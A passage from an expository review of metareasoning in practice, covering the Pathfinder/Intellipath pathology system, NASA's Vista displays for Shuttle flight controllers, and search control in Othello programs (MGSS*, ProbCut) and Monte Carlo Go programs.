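| Best diagnosis matched the standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss from wrong diagnoses | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

At $20 per micromort, the better network was worth about $6,000 a case to the patient. Building it took about 40 more hours, so by the researchers' estimate the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. These estimates are uncertain because all the losses came from the few cases in which a version of the network missed the standard diagnosis. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

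The researchers concluded that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as its expert. However, they measured accuracy against Nathwani's own judgement of each case, which he based on the same list of features the program received, and he had also supplied the program's probabilities. The study therefore tested how well Pathfinder reproduced his reasoning from a given list, not whether the diagnoses were correct. Heckerman and Nathwani chose this standard because, in a separate study that used the true diagnosis as the standard, a non-expert's mistakes in recognising features were large enough to hide the difference between the two versions.

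A later trial tested pathologists on real slides. The project had planned a randomised trial at several centres, according to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (Nathwani, 1997) reports results for 19 pathologists and 30 biopsies on which two experts had agreed a diagnosis. Ten pathologists diagnosed the first 15 slides with Pathfinder while nine worked without it, and the groups then switched for the other 15.

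Pathologists were right 40 percent of the time with Pathfinder and 32 percent without it. The group that received it second improved from 27 to 44 percent, while the group that gave it up went from 35 to 37 percent. Those who gave it up may have learned from the program, but the second set of slides may also have been easier. Comparing the groups on the same slides controls for difficulty. Pathfinder's users led by 8 points on the first set and 7 on the second, so the benefit was modest but consistent.

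Pathfinder matched Nathwani's judgement in 50 of 53 cases when both worked from the same list, but pathologists who used it were wrong about most of the slides. The two studies used different cases and standards, so their results are not directly comparable. The most likely explanation for much of the gap is that Pathfinder depended on what its users saw through the microscope. Nathwani found that the program was significantly better than the pathologists at combining features into a diagnosis. More computation would not have helped a user who misread the tissue.

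### Intellipath on the market

The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling Intellipath in North America in 1988, to practising pathologists and trainees. It ran on ordinary MS-DOS computers and came with a videodisc of images, so users unsure about a feature could look at typical and unusual examples. It also included reference texts and a tool for writing reports. Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues describe its purpose in *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology* as helping pathologists learn and teach as well as diagnose.

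Heckerman and colleagues called the product a commercial success and counted about 200 pathologists using it in the early 1990s. That is a small number for a national profession, but enough to count as deployed. By then there were also versions for other tissues, including breast, skin, bone and stomach. According to the Stanford teaching slide *Pathfinder*, the commercial version eventually covered about 20 tissue types.

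The first buyers probably had a simpler program than the one in the published evaluations, because the team connected its newest version to Intellipath only around 1992. Both the older and newer versions of Pathfinder calculated the value of observing a feature by looking one step ahead. Intellipath is therefore good evidence that a commercial product could calculate the value of information for each case. It did not use explicit metareasoning, because the calculation chose observations for a person to make, and the program always ran its own inference to completion.

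### Vista's displays for Shuttle flight controllers

The Space Shuttle had two large engines for entering and leaving orbit, and three groups of small thrusters for finer movements. Flight controllers in Houston watched pressures, temperatures and valve positions for all of them on one crowded screen, and called up tables of numbers when something looked wrong. If a problem appeared while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to shut it down. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

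The Vista project began in 1991 as a collaboration between NASA and Rockwell, the aerospace company where Horvitz then worked. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* how it grew out of the earlier work on controlling computation. Vista balanced the completeness of a display against the difficulty of reading it, rather than precision against delay. Horvitz and his colleagues cited psychological studies showing that people can keep only five to nine items in mind at once, and perhaps only two when they face many distractions.

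Vista-I, a prototype that tested these ideas, used a belief network to calculate the probability of each engine fault, including sensor faults. When the probability that an engine was normal fell below a threshold, the program turned that engine's button red and enlarged its panel. It also listed the possible faults twice, once by probability and once by the expected loss from delaying a response. The panels kept their relative positions as they changed size, so that controllers would not have to search for them. The propulsion team reviewed the prototype and was enthusiastic.

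Vista-II ran on Mission Control's workstations and received live data from the Shuttle. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes the program during its certification. It ranked the faults, and it also ranked four possible actions by expected utility: continue firing, stop, or switch to one of two backup arrangements. The utilities came from surveys of all the controllers who monitored these engine firings.

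*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), a mid-1990s paper that went online in 2013, reports that Vista-II entered service in 1993. Horvitz and Barry were then preparing a successor, Vista-III, which they expected NASA to certify within a year. Vista-II was therefore in operational use for at least about two years. The published accounts give no retirement date, but the system cannot have supported missions after the last Shuttle flight in 2011.

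### The value of showing information

For Vista-III, Horvitz and Barry proposed a more exact way to choose what to show. The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is how much the controller's decision would improve if she were shown a piece of data the computer already has. The program predicts what she would do with and without that data, then scores both actions using its own best estimate, which is based on all the data.

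Suppose an engine is firing and a pressure reading drops. From the main screen, the controller would put the probability of a real engine failure at 60 percent. A graph that is not on the screen shows that the sensor has been drifting, and with it the probability is only 10 percent. The utilities are:

| | Engine has failed | Engine is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Continue firing | 0 | 1.0 |
| Stop firing | 0.8 | 0.7 |

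Without the graph, the controller expects 0.4 from continuing and 0.76 from stopping, so she stops. But the program puts the probability of failure at 10 percent, which makes stopping worth 0.71 and continuing 0.9. If the controller would continue after seeing the graph, its EVRI is 0.9 − 0.71 = 0.19. If the delay from reading it lowers the value by 0.05, the net value is 0.14 and the program should show it. If the graph would not change her decision, its EVRI is zero.

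EVRI assumes that the controller would draw the same conclusions as the program from the data she sees. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) instead uses a model of how the person would react. Suppose a trainee would correctly continue firing only half the time after seeing the graph, and would otherwise stop. The graph improves the trainee's expected result by half of 0.19, or 0.095. If the trainee also reads more slowly, so that the delay lowers that result by 0.10, the EVDI is −0.005. The program should then show the graph to the expert but not to the trainee.

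Neither measure saves computation, because the program must complete its own inference before it can judge what is worth showing, and then calculate what a person would conclude from only part of the data. Checking every combination of data would take too long, since 20 items can make more than a million. Horvitz and Barry suggested considering one item at a time, or comparing a few displays designed in advance.

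Horvitz and Barry had built EVRI into a prototype of Vista-III, where it highlighted important data in colour. Vista-II, the version in service, chose its displays more simply. It showed a detailed list of faults when the probability of any fault passed a threshold, which the user could move with a slider. The team had also set in advance how much detail to show in each phase of flight. Vista-II calculated expected utilities to rank the controllers' actions, but it decided what to show them largely with compiled rules.

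It also had two rules for limiting its inference. On each cycle it converted the sensor readings into categories such as low, normal or high, and updated the belief network only if a category had changed. It saved computation this way without estimating the value of the updates it skipped.

The second rule, called auto-freeze, is closer to metareasoning. Once the probability of a fault passed another threshold set by the user, 80 percent in the example that Barry and colleagues show, the program stopped updating its probabilities and displays. Some faults give a clear signal at first and then start to look like something else, so later calculations could replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Auto-freeze is a compiled control rule that limits computation to prevent this error, not to save processor time.

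### Obstacles in clinics and control rooms

Building these systems was a bigger obstacle than running them. In the foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), Edward Shortliffe, who developed the medical program MYCIN, gives four reasons why researchers in medical AI gave up on probability theory in the 1970s. Only one is the amount of computation. The others are the false assumption that symptoms are independent, the difficulty of collecting large numbers of probabilities, and the difficulty of changing them later.

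Pathfinder ran into all three. Heckerman and Nathwani first tried and failed to draw the whole network directly. Heckerman then had Nathwani compare two easily confused diseases at a time, considering only the features that distinguish them, and wrote software that merged the small networks into a large one. This took about 35 hours. Another technique let Nathwani give one probability for a whole group of diseases, which cut the probabilities he had to supply from about 75,000 to 14,000.

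Describing how bad each misdiagnosis would be took another 60 hours. Nathwani spent four months building and evaluating the decision-theoretic version. Even then, changing one probability could leave a gap elsewhere in the network, and one such mistake caused an error in the 53-case study.

The specialists also had to agree on what their words meant. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, a sign of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if a section of a certain size had one to five of them, while another set the limit at ten. Four experts met to settle such definitions, and Nathwani decided the ones they could not agree on.

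Heckerman and colleagues reported in 1989 that users found Pathfinder confusing when it followed decision theory directly. Its questions compared individual diseases, whereas pathologists preferred to separate broad groups first and move between subproblems in a familiar order. The team added ways to group the diseases as pathologists did, so users could choose a style of reasoning they understood. Entering features was a separate problem for experts, who usually recognised a disease at a glance and, when asked for features, listed mostly the ones that confirmed it.

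A program that recommended a diagnosis would ideally use the patient's own preferences, but asking every patient would take too long and cost too much. Limiting Pathfinder to questions avoided most of this problem and left the diagnosis to the doctor.

Heckerman and Nathwani noted that experts worry about being sued or embarrassed if they misdiagnose a disease. They tried to keep these worries out of Nathwani's utilities by asking him to imagine that he was the patient. They did not report that legal liability had discouraged anyone from using the program.

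Vista had to be certified before it could move from prototype to control room, and the team wrote the utility models by hand because it had no commercial software for them. Controllers could override the automatic displays and open any screen themselves. EVDI requires a model of how users at different levels of training would react, and Horvitz and Barry were concerned about the work needed to build one. They thought EVRI was better for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and that EVDI would be more useful in training.

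## Othello: choosing which positions to search by their expected value

MGSS*, Russell and Wefald's Othello program, tested explicit metareasoning under much more favourable conditions than those Pathfinder and Vista faced. Pathfinder's designers spent months collecting probabilities and preferences from an expert, and Vista had to be certified before it could be used in a control room. Othello has neither obstacle, because its rules define success and a program can play as many test games as its author likes. Nearly all the program's work is also computation that a controller could direct.

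In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) puts the average number of legal moves at about ten and the number of possible positions at about 10²⁸, so for most of the game a program can look only part of the way ahead.

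### Looking ahead with alpha-beta

A game program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, forming a tree in which each node is a position. At a set depth the program stops and applies an evaluation function to each position there, which estimates from the arrangement of discs how far ahead the program will finish. It then works back up the tree, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. This procedure is called minimax.

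Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it 4 discs ahead, and the first reply it examines to move B leaves it only 1 disc ahead. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1 disc, and the program can skip the other replies.

Marsland and Björnsson write in *From Minimax to Manhattan*, a survey of computer chess, that alpha-beta at its best visits about the square root of the number of nodes that minimax visits. If every position has ten moves and the search is six moves deep, minimax evaluates a million final positions and alpha-beta at its best evaluates 1,999. The program must examine good moves first to get near that figure, because finding a strong reply early lets it skip the remaining replies.

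### What it is worth to expand a position

Alpha-beta skips only positions that cannot affect the minimax answer. MGSS* instead grows its tree one step at a time, and before each step it estimates how likely that step is to change the chosen move and how much better the new move would be.

Suppose again that move A is worth 4 discs. The opponent has two replies to move B, one that leaves the program 2 discs ahead and one that leaves it 6 ahead. The opponent would choose the first, so B is worth 2. The program could get a better estimate by expanding the position after the first reply, which means generating and evaluating the moves available there.

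Suppose earlier Othello positions suggest a 30 percent chance that the estimate will rise to 5 and a 10 percent chance that it will rise to 8. Otherwise, it will be below 4. If it rises to 5, the program would switch to B and gain 1 disc. If it rises to 8, the opponent would switch to the second reply, so B would be worth 6 and the program would gain 2. The expected benefit of expanding the position is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 discs.

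Russell writes this as

E(Δ) = ∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

Here α is the value of the current best move, and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's value after the computation. Values below α contribute nothing, because the program would keep its first choice. For a position that follows the current best move, the calculation is reversed, because the benefit comes from finding that the move is worse than the second-best one.

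As in Russell's general procedure, the program subtracts a time penalty from the benefit of each search step and plays its move once no step has a positive net benefit.

Evaluating the integral for every position in the tree would take too long, so the program first discards positions that cannot change the choice of move. Russell gives four tests for positions that follow a move other than the current best one. The simplest test rules out any position that follows an irrelevant one.

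A position where it is the program's turn must also be the opponent's best known reply. The second reply to B, worth 6, does not meet this condition. Raising its value would not change B's value, and lowering it could only make B's value worse.

When it is the opponent's turn, the position is worth searching only if it could still beat the program's other options along the same line. Suppose that after the first reply to B, the program can already get 2 discs from one continuation, but in another the opponent has an answer that limits the program to 1. Searching more of the opponent's answers cannot raise the second continuation above 1, so the program drops it, much as alpha-beta would.

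The last test bounds how much a good search result could raise a move's value. If the second reply to B were worth 3 instead of 6, B could be worth at most 3, however well the first reply turned out. Since A is worth 4, expanding the position after the first reply would be pointless.

The original MGSS* generated all the moves from a position at once. Russell's 1990 version, MGSS2, generates them one at a time, so it has to estimate the value of positions it has only partly examined. Suppose the opponent has ten replies and the program has looked at four. If each of the other six has a 20 percent chance of being worse for the program than any it has seen, the chance that at least one is worse is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. The program lowers its estimate to allow for this and may never need to look at all ten.

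### Sixty times fewer nodes

Russell tested MGSS2 against a standard alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function. The programs started from random positions and alternated colours. For each tournament, he set MGSS2's penalty for computation time so that it would play at least as well as its opponent, so the node counts reflect how much search each program needed for roughly equal play.

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Games won (MGSS2–alpha-beta) | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes | Ratio |
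|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8–8 | 9,280 | 44,866 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 6–2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 | 60.8 |

Eight games are too few to show that MGSS2 was the stronger player at depth 6, since it would score at least that well against an equal opponent about 14 percent of the time. But the difference in node counts is much too large to be luck, and it grew with depth.

But games are played against a clock, and Russell gives no running times. Since running time is the number of nodes multiplied by the time per node, MGSS2 would have been faster than alpha-beta at depth 6 only if it spent, on average, less than about 60 times as long on each node. At depth 2 the limit was below 5 times.

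Alpha-beta does little at each node beyond generating moves and comparing a few numbers. MGSS2 must also maintain bounds throughout its tree and estimate the value of each candidate step. Russell conceded that his full formula was "not that easy to evaluate on the fly". His precomputed tables helped, but tables for deeper positions would have been too large, so the program approximated a chain of several functions by the one that mattered most.

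He also doubted that the approach would carry over easily to more complicated problems, where he did not expect designers to find exact formulas for the value of a computation. He suggested learning those values from experience instead.

### Problems with MGSS*, and Baum and Smith's repairs

In his MIT survey *Rational partial state-graph search*, Michael Frank credits MGSS* with the first principled rule for deciding when to stop searching. He also warns that better performance for a given number of nodes does not guarantee better performance in a given time, and he lists four drawbacks of the original program.

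The most fundamental is the single-step assumption, which Russell and Wefald themselves called "untenable in general". Suppose move A is estimated at 4, and the opponent's two replies to move B are estimated at 2 and 3. B can overtake A only if both of those estimates rise above 4. No single expansion can raise both, so MGSS* gives each expansion a value of zero and stops searching. Frank writes that a search reaches this condition very quickly in practice. The program then moves even if it has plenty of time left.

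A second drawback is that the running time grew faster than the tree, so the average time per node rose and the break-even condition became harder to meet in longer searches. MGSS* also modeled its errors as normally distributed, which required messy approximations as it passed estimates up the tree. Finally, it used probabilities to decide where to search but chose its move by ordinary minimax, as if the estimates at the bottom of the tree were exact. Russell's 1990 version had already replaced the plain minimum and maximum in this last step with expected values.

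Eric Baum and Warren Smith, at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, designed a search that removed most of these problems. Frank explains the method from an early draft of their work. Their program describes each uncertain value as a short list of possible values with probabilities instead of a normal curve, and can combine these lists exactly.

Suppose the program will face a choice between two moves. The first is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6 discs, and the second is worth 2. Minimax compares the averages, 3 and 2, and values the position at 3. But by the time the position arises, further search will probably have shown whether the first move is worth 0 or 6. The program will then take the first move if it is worth 6 and the second if not, so the position is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

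Baum and Smith also dropped the single-step assumption. They measure a position's importance by how much expanding it is likely to change the estimated benefit of all further search. In the example with replies worth 2 and 3, expanding the first reply has value under this measure, because a good result makes the second worth examining and a bad one lets the program stop searching B.

To control the running time, their program expands a fixed fraction of the tree's end positions in each round before it recalculates anything. Growing the tree to 1,000 end positions would take about 500,000 visits if the program revisited the whole tree after adding each one, but only about 2,000 if each round doubles the tree. Frank reports an estimate for chess in which growing the tree takes 2.2 times as long as evaluating the final tree once. However, a program working in large batches cannot quickly follow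 a single long forced sequence, because it expands many other positions at every step.

The method still approximates by treating the errors at different positions as independent and by adding up the importance of separate positions, although Baum and Smith had proved that no such sum can be exactly right. Baum and Smith (1997) report in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* that real games violated the independence assumption significantly. Their way of valuing a tree nevertheless produced significantly better play than minimax when both used the same tree.

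The full program also beat a highly ranked alpha-beta Othello program of comparable design, even when that program had considerably more time, and it performed well against the three top programs on the Internet Othello Server. Baum and Smith reported that its running time was proportional to the size of the search tree and that its efficiency was within a small constant factor of alpha-beta's. A carefully designed Othello program could therefore calculate the value of its own search steps and, despite the overhead of this metareasoning, still win timed games against a conventional program.

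### How close alpha-beta was to its own limit

The strongest Othello programs kept using alpha-beta, which programmers had spent decades improving. The main improvements were a table of positions already examined, so that the program did not search them twice, and better guesses about which move to try first.

Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how much more these improvements could gain. For tournament programs that played chess, checkers and Othello, they computed the smallest search that alpha-beta could make if it always tried the right move first. All three programs' searches were within a small factor of that size. In positions that the programs had searched deeply, the first move they tried was good enough to end the search there more than 90 percent of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, Keyano, the Othello program, achieved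 this about 75 percent of the time.

The true minimum is smaller still, because when several moves are good enough to end the search at a position, one of them may take much less work to check. Plaat and colleagues could not compute that minimum, but they found searches in Othello that were 1.5 to 1.6 times smaller than the usual benchmark. They concluded that alpha-beta was less efficient than most people believed. But much extra calculation at every node would cancel a saving of that size.

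Better move ordering for alpha-beta would also have lowered Russell's ratio of 60. If his node counts are totals for each tournament, as their size suggests, alpha-beta examined roughly 20,000 nodes per move at depth 6 and MGSS2 roughly 300. With ideal ordering and ten moves per position, alpha-beta needs about 3,400 nodes for the same search. The ratio would then have been about 11, and the break-even limit on time per node would have fallen with it.

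Another algorithm had already lost its advantage in this way. SSS*, which George Stockman published in 1979, examines the most promising positions first, and he proved that it never evaluates more final positions than plain alpha-beta. Simulations on artificial trees suggested large savings, but the algorithm had to keep a long sorted list of positions in memory. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) showed in *SSS\* = α-β + TT* that a series of alpha-beta searches with a table of earlier results does the same work without the list. When they tried this version in real programs for the same three games, it evaluated about as many final positions as a well-engineered alpha-beta search, and sometimes more.

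These limits apply only to programs that must return the exact minimax value at a fixed depth. MGSS* and Baum and Smith's program can instead ignore lines that probably do not matter. Logistello did the same without explicit metareasoning, and gained far more than a factor of 1.6.

### ProbCut: a threshold fitted in advance

Michael Buro's Logistello was the dominant Othello program of the mid-1990s. In August 1997 it beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none on an ordinary PC. Buro describes ProbCut, the rule Logistello used to skip unpromising lines, in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*.

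The rule relies on the fact that a shallow search is a good predictor of a deeper one. Before the program searches a position eight moves deep, it searches four moves deep and asks whether the deeper result is likely to fall outside the range that could affect its choice. Buro assumed a linear relationship between the two results,

v₈ = a · v₄ + b + e

where v₄ and v₈ are the shallow and deep results and e is a random error. He estimated a, b and the typical size of the error from a large number of training positions, then played tournaments to find the best margin of safety. It came to 1.5 standard deviations.

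Suppose that the deep result equals the shallow one on average, with a standard deviation of 3 discs, so the margin is 4.5. The opponent will avoid the position being examined if it is worth at least 6 discs to the program. If the shallow search returns 11, the program skips the deep search, since 11 − 4.5 is more than 6. With that margin, it will be wrong less than 7 percent of the time. If the shallow search returns 9, the program runs the deep search. With ideal move ordering, the shallow search takes only about 1 percent as much computation as the deep one, so it adds little work even when the deep search is still needed.

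ProbCut addresses nearly the same question as MGSS*, whether searching a position further could change the decision. It decides by making one comparison with a number that Buro fitted before the game. It does not calculate how much the program would gain from more search or weigh that gain against the time it would take, so it is a compiled control rule.

With ProbCut, Logistello scored 74 percent in 70 games against a version that searched every line to full depth. An improved form, Multi-ProbCut, makes these checks at several depths and uses separate margins for the opening and the middle game. It won about 80 percent of games against full-depth search when both had equal time, and was equally strong with one twenty-fifth of the time.

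That factor of 25 is measured in clock time, so it includes the time spent on the checks. It also supports Russell and Wefald's view of what was wrong with conventional search. Buro concluded that alpha-beta "wastes most of its time by analyzing irrelevant variations". The metareasoning gap between full-depth search and ideal control was therefore large in Othello, but a rule of a few lines of code could close much of it.

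Buro knew of the alternatives. His survey cites Baum and Smith's paper, and he wrote it at the institute where they had developed their program. He objected that searches that always expand the most promising position must keep the whole tree in memory, whereas alpha-beta can discard a line once it has finished with it. Logistello examined about 160,000 positions a second. At 16 bytes for the board alone, storing every position from one minute's search would take about 150 megabytes, several times what an ordinary PC had in 1997. The objection is strongest for programs with fast evaluation functions, such as Buro's, because they fill memory sooner.

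Much of Logistello's strength also came from fast evaluation. Buro fitted about 1.2 million weights to several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Replacing his previous evaluation function with this one strengthened the program about as much as a tenfold increase in speed would have.

Later Othello programs kept this design. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) calls Edax arguably the strongest open-source Othello engine and describes it as a highly optimised alpha-beta search with table-based evaluation. Edax uses hand-tuned rules to decide when to search more deeply, for example in preparation for the endgame. In 2023, Takizawa used a modified version of Edax on a supercomputer to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

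Takuto Yamana's Othello engine Egaroucid uses a variant of alpha-beta search rather than Monte Carlo tree search, a choice he discusses in *Egaroucid Technical Explanation* (updated November 2025). Alpha-beta suits Othello because the game has few legal moves per position and has had accurate evaluation functions since Logistello. With 30 of the game's 60 moves left, a personal computer can search to the end in about ten seconds or less, so a controller would have little to decide in the second half of the game.

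## Go programs: choosing simulations and managing the clock

Russell expected metareasoning to be much more effective in Go than in Othello, because a Go program can ignore more moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, counted an average of 90 legal moves per position even on a 13 × 13 board, roughly ten times as many as in Othello.

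Alpha-beta search never produced a strong Go program. One reason, according to Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, is that most Go positions are hard to evaluate from the board alone. Chess programs can end a line of search at a quiet position, where no capture is available, but most Go positions are unsettled even then.

### Judging positions with simulated games

Around 2006, Coulom and others turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it and counting the wins. In each simulated game, the program starts at the current position and uses a selection rule to choose among the moves in its tree. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and plays quick moves until the game ends. It then records the result at every position along the way. After thousands of simulations, it usually plays the move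 it has tried most often.

This is a flexible computation, because the program can stop after any simulation and still have a move ready.

The usual selection rule is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It picks the move with the highest score, where

score = w + √(2 ln N / n)

Here w is the fraction of the move's simulations that ended in a win, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. Suppose a program has run 1,000 simulations from a position. Move A has won 60 percent of its 900, and move B has won 45 percent of its 100. A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.45 + 0.37 = 0.82, so the next simulation tries B. The second term rises slowly while a move goes untried, so the program returns to every move from time to time.

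UCT is a compiled control rule, because it never estimates what a simulation is worth.

### Why UCT misfits the choice of a move

UCT adapts a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and keeps whatever each pull pays. She has to try every machine to find the best one, but pulls on the others earn less on average. Her cumulative regret is the total she loses compared with always playing the best machine, and UCT's bandit rule keeps it close to the minimum.

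A Go program loses nothing when a simulated game goes badly, since only the move it finally plays counts. Tolpin and Shimony (2012) argue in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* that the program should therefore minimise simple regret, the expected difference in value between the best move and the one it chooses. They cite a result that a rule with lower cumulative regret often has higher simple regret.

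Suppose two moves have true win rates of 60 and 50 percent in simulations. After 100,000 simulations, UCT will have tried the weaker move only about 1,700 times. The program's estimate of the gap between them then has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if it had divided the simulations equally. Either estimate is easily precise enough to choose the right move, so the program should have stopped much earlier. But bandit rules are designed for an endless series of pulls, and Hay and colleagues point out that UCT therefore has no way to determine when to stop.

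Tolpin and Shimony changed only how the program picks the first move of each simulation, since that is where it is choosing what to play. One of their rules tries the current favourite half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining moves. They kept UCT deeper in the tree, because the program mainly needs an accurate value for each position there. The combination usually had lower simple regret than UCT on artificial trees, and it found better routes in a standard problem about sailing across a lake.

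### Valuing simulations by their effect on the move

A more direct approach is to calculate the value of each simulation, but the single-step assumption causes the same problem as in MGSS*. If A has won 600 of 1,000 simulations and B 500 of 1,000, no single result can put B ahead, so every simulation has a value of zero.

Hay and colleagues instead considered what the program could gain by spending all its remaining simulations on one move. They could not calculate this exactly without knowing how the results were distributed, so they used an upper bound. Per simulation, for any move other than the favourite, it is

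2(1 − w₁)/n · e^(−1.37(w₁ − w)²n)

where w₁ is the favourite's win rate. The factor 1 − w₁ is the most the program could gain by switching, and the exponential limits the chance that the other move overtakes. Dividing by n allows for the fact that one more result hardly changes the average of a move the program has already tried many times.

If two moves have win rates of 60 and 50 percent, the bound is about 0.002 after 100 simulations of the weaker move and about 0.0000004 after 600. The program is doing explicit metareasoning because it simulates the move with the highest bound and stops when every bound is below a set cost per simulation.

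The researchers built the rule into Pachi, an open-source Go program, and played it against Pachi's ordinary UCT search on a 9 × 9 board. Simulations saved on one move could be used on the next. With a cost of one millionth, chosen by experiment, the new version won 64 percent of 1,000 games at 10,000 simulations per move. The gain was largest at intermediate limits, because stopping early led to bad moves when simulations were few, and saving some for later helped little when there were many.

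In an earlier test, Tolpin and Shimony (*VOI-aware MCTS*, 2012) gave both programs the same average number of simulations, and their rule still beat UCT at most settings.

These experiments counted simulations rather than seconds. The rule's overhead was probably small, because its formula takes only a few operations while each simulation plays out a whole game. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used a weaker version of Pachi's UCT search, because the extra features of the stronger versions would have obscured the effect. Competitive programs already added Go knowledge to UCT, and neither paper tested whether the rule would improve those programs.

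Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2010), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tried a more computationally demanding method at IBM. Their program keeps a probability distribution for the value of each position and combines these up the tree. It favours moves with a high average value or a lot of remaining uncertainty. It does not compare the benefit of a simulation with the computing time it takes, so it is closer to UCT than to explicit metareasoning, but its overhead is much higher than UCT's. The table shows how it compared with UCT on artificial trees. The lower figure in each range comes from tests in which the program started with wrong assumptions about the payoffs.

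| Tree | Reduction in simulations needed | Slowdown, instant simulations | Slowdown, 0.1 ms simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels, 5 moves each | 1.6–1.7 times | 6.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 levels, 20 moves each | 3.1–4.3 times | 8.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 levels, 5 moves each | 2.3 to over 100 times | 8.3 times | 1.6 times |

The method's overhead usually outweighs the saving when simulations take almost no time. It comes out ahead on all three trees when each simulation takes a tenth of a millisecond, which is typical of 9 × 9 Go. But in actual Go, it had no advantage over UCT. The values of neighbouring moves in Go are correlated, and Tesauro and colleagues had only crude estimates of these correlations.

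Researchers have continued to refine the theory. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) accounts for what the program can still find out after it moves. It compares this to choosing between a room with two closed boxes of money and a room with five, when you may take the money from only one box. If you can look inside the boxes after entering, the room with five is better, even though the average box is worth the same in both. The paper's methods were competitive with the best alternatives. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) still lists learned estimates of the value of computation as a next step.

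### Dividing the clock among the moves

In most computer Go tournaments, each program has a fixed total time and loses if it runs out. In *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* (2010), Huang, Coulom and Lin tested ways of dividing that time among moves, using Huang's program Erica. Erica had 40 seconds for each 19 × 19 game against GNU Go, an older program that does not use Monte Carlo search.

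The simplest method spends a constant fraction of the remaining time on each move. Erica won 13 percent of its games with a fraction of 1/20 and 43 percent with 1/80, although it used less time overall with 1/80. After 60 moves, when the hardest fights are often still to come, fewer than 2 of the 40 seconds remain at 1/20, compared with about 19 at 1/80.

| Rules, each added to those above | Games won |
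|---|---|
| 1/80 of the remaining time | 43.2% |
| Smaller fractions in the opening | 47.4% |
| Half as much time again if the most-tried move does not have the highest score | 54.6% |
| Twice the time if the estimated chance of winning is below 40% | 60.0% |

Each figure comes from 500 games, with a standard error of about 2 points. Searching during the opponent's turn also raised one version's win rate from 54.8 to 67.4 percent, though this probably exaggerates the benefit because GNU Go took more time than Erica.

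The opening schedule is a fixed policy, since it depends only on the move number. The two rules that extend the search are compiled control rules. One applies when the most-tried move does not have the highest score. A little more search could easily change the choice then, so the rule roughly tests whether more computation is worth doing. The other applies in losing positions. When Baier and Winands tested a version of this rule in another program, Orego, it mostly gave more time to early moves, and a schedule that copied its average time for each stage of the game did equally well.

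### Stopping when the choice cannot change

Baier and Winands got their best results from a rule that ends a search early. Suppose the program plans 10,000 simulations and, after 7,000, has tried move A 4,500 times and the runner-up, move B, 1,400 times. Even if all 3,000 remaining simulations tried B, it would reach only 4,400. The program plays the move it has tried most, so it can stop and play A.

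The remaining simulations cannot improve this move and use up time, so their value of computation is negative, like that of the driver's calculation about a back road that cannot beat her usual route. The program can work this out by subtraction, without using probabilities. By stopping, it loses only the simulations that might have been useful for its next move.

In practice, the runner-up never gets all the remaining simulations. Baier and Winands therefore let the program stop when

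r · p < v₁ − v₂

where r is the number of simulations remaining, v₁ and v₂ are the counts for the two leading moves, and p is the fraction of r that the runner-up can expect. With p = 1 the rule is safe, because it never changes the move. The best value in their 13 × 13 tests was 0.4. A program with 5,000 simulations left could then stop once the favourite led by more than 2,000, at a small risk of missing a better move.

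Orego had 30 seconds a game and played 5,000 games against GNU Go with each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won |
|---|---|
| Remaining time divided equally among the expected moves | 25.5% |
| Same, with safe stopping | 25.3% |
| Safe stopping, with planned times doubled | 36.7% |
| Stopping with p = 0.4, planned times multiplied by 2.5 | 39.1% |
| Erica's rules | 35.3% |

Safe stopping alone gained nothing because the time it saved accumulated until the end of the game, when most games were already decided. Planning longer searches from the start moved the saved time to earlier moves. A version that copied the best rule's average timing without looking at the simulations won 32.8 percent of its games. So about half of the improvement over equal division came from moving time earlier in the game, and the rest from choosing which positions to cut short.

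When it spent the same time on every move, Orego needed 49 seconds a game to do as well, which is 63 percent more time. Orego won about 60 percent of games against a copy of itself using Erica's rules, on both 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 boards. That is close to the 64 percent Hay and colleagues obtained by estimating the value of each simulation, although the boards and opponents differed.

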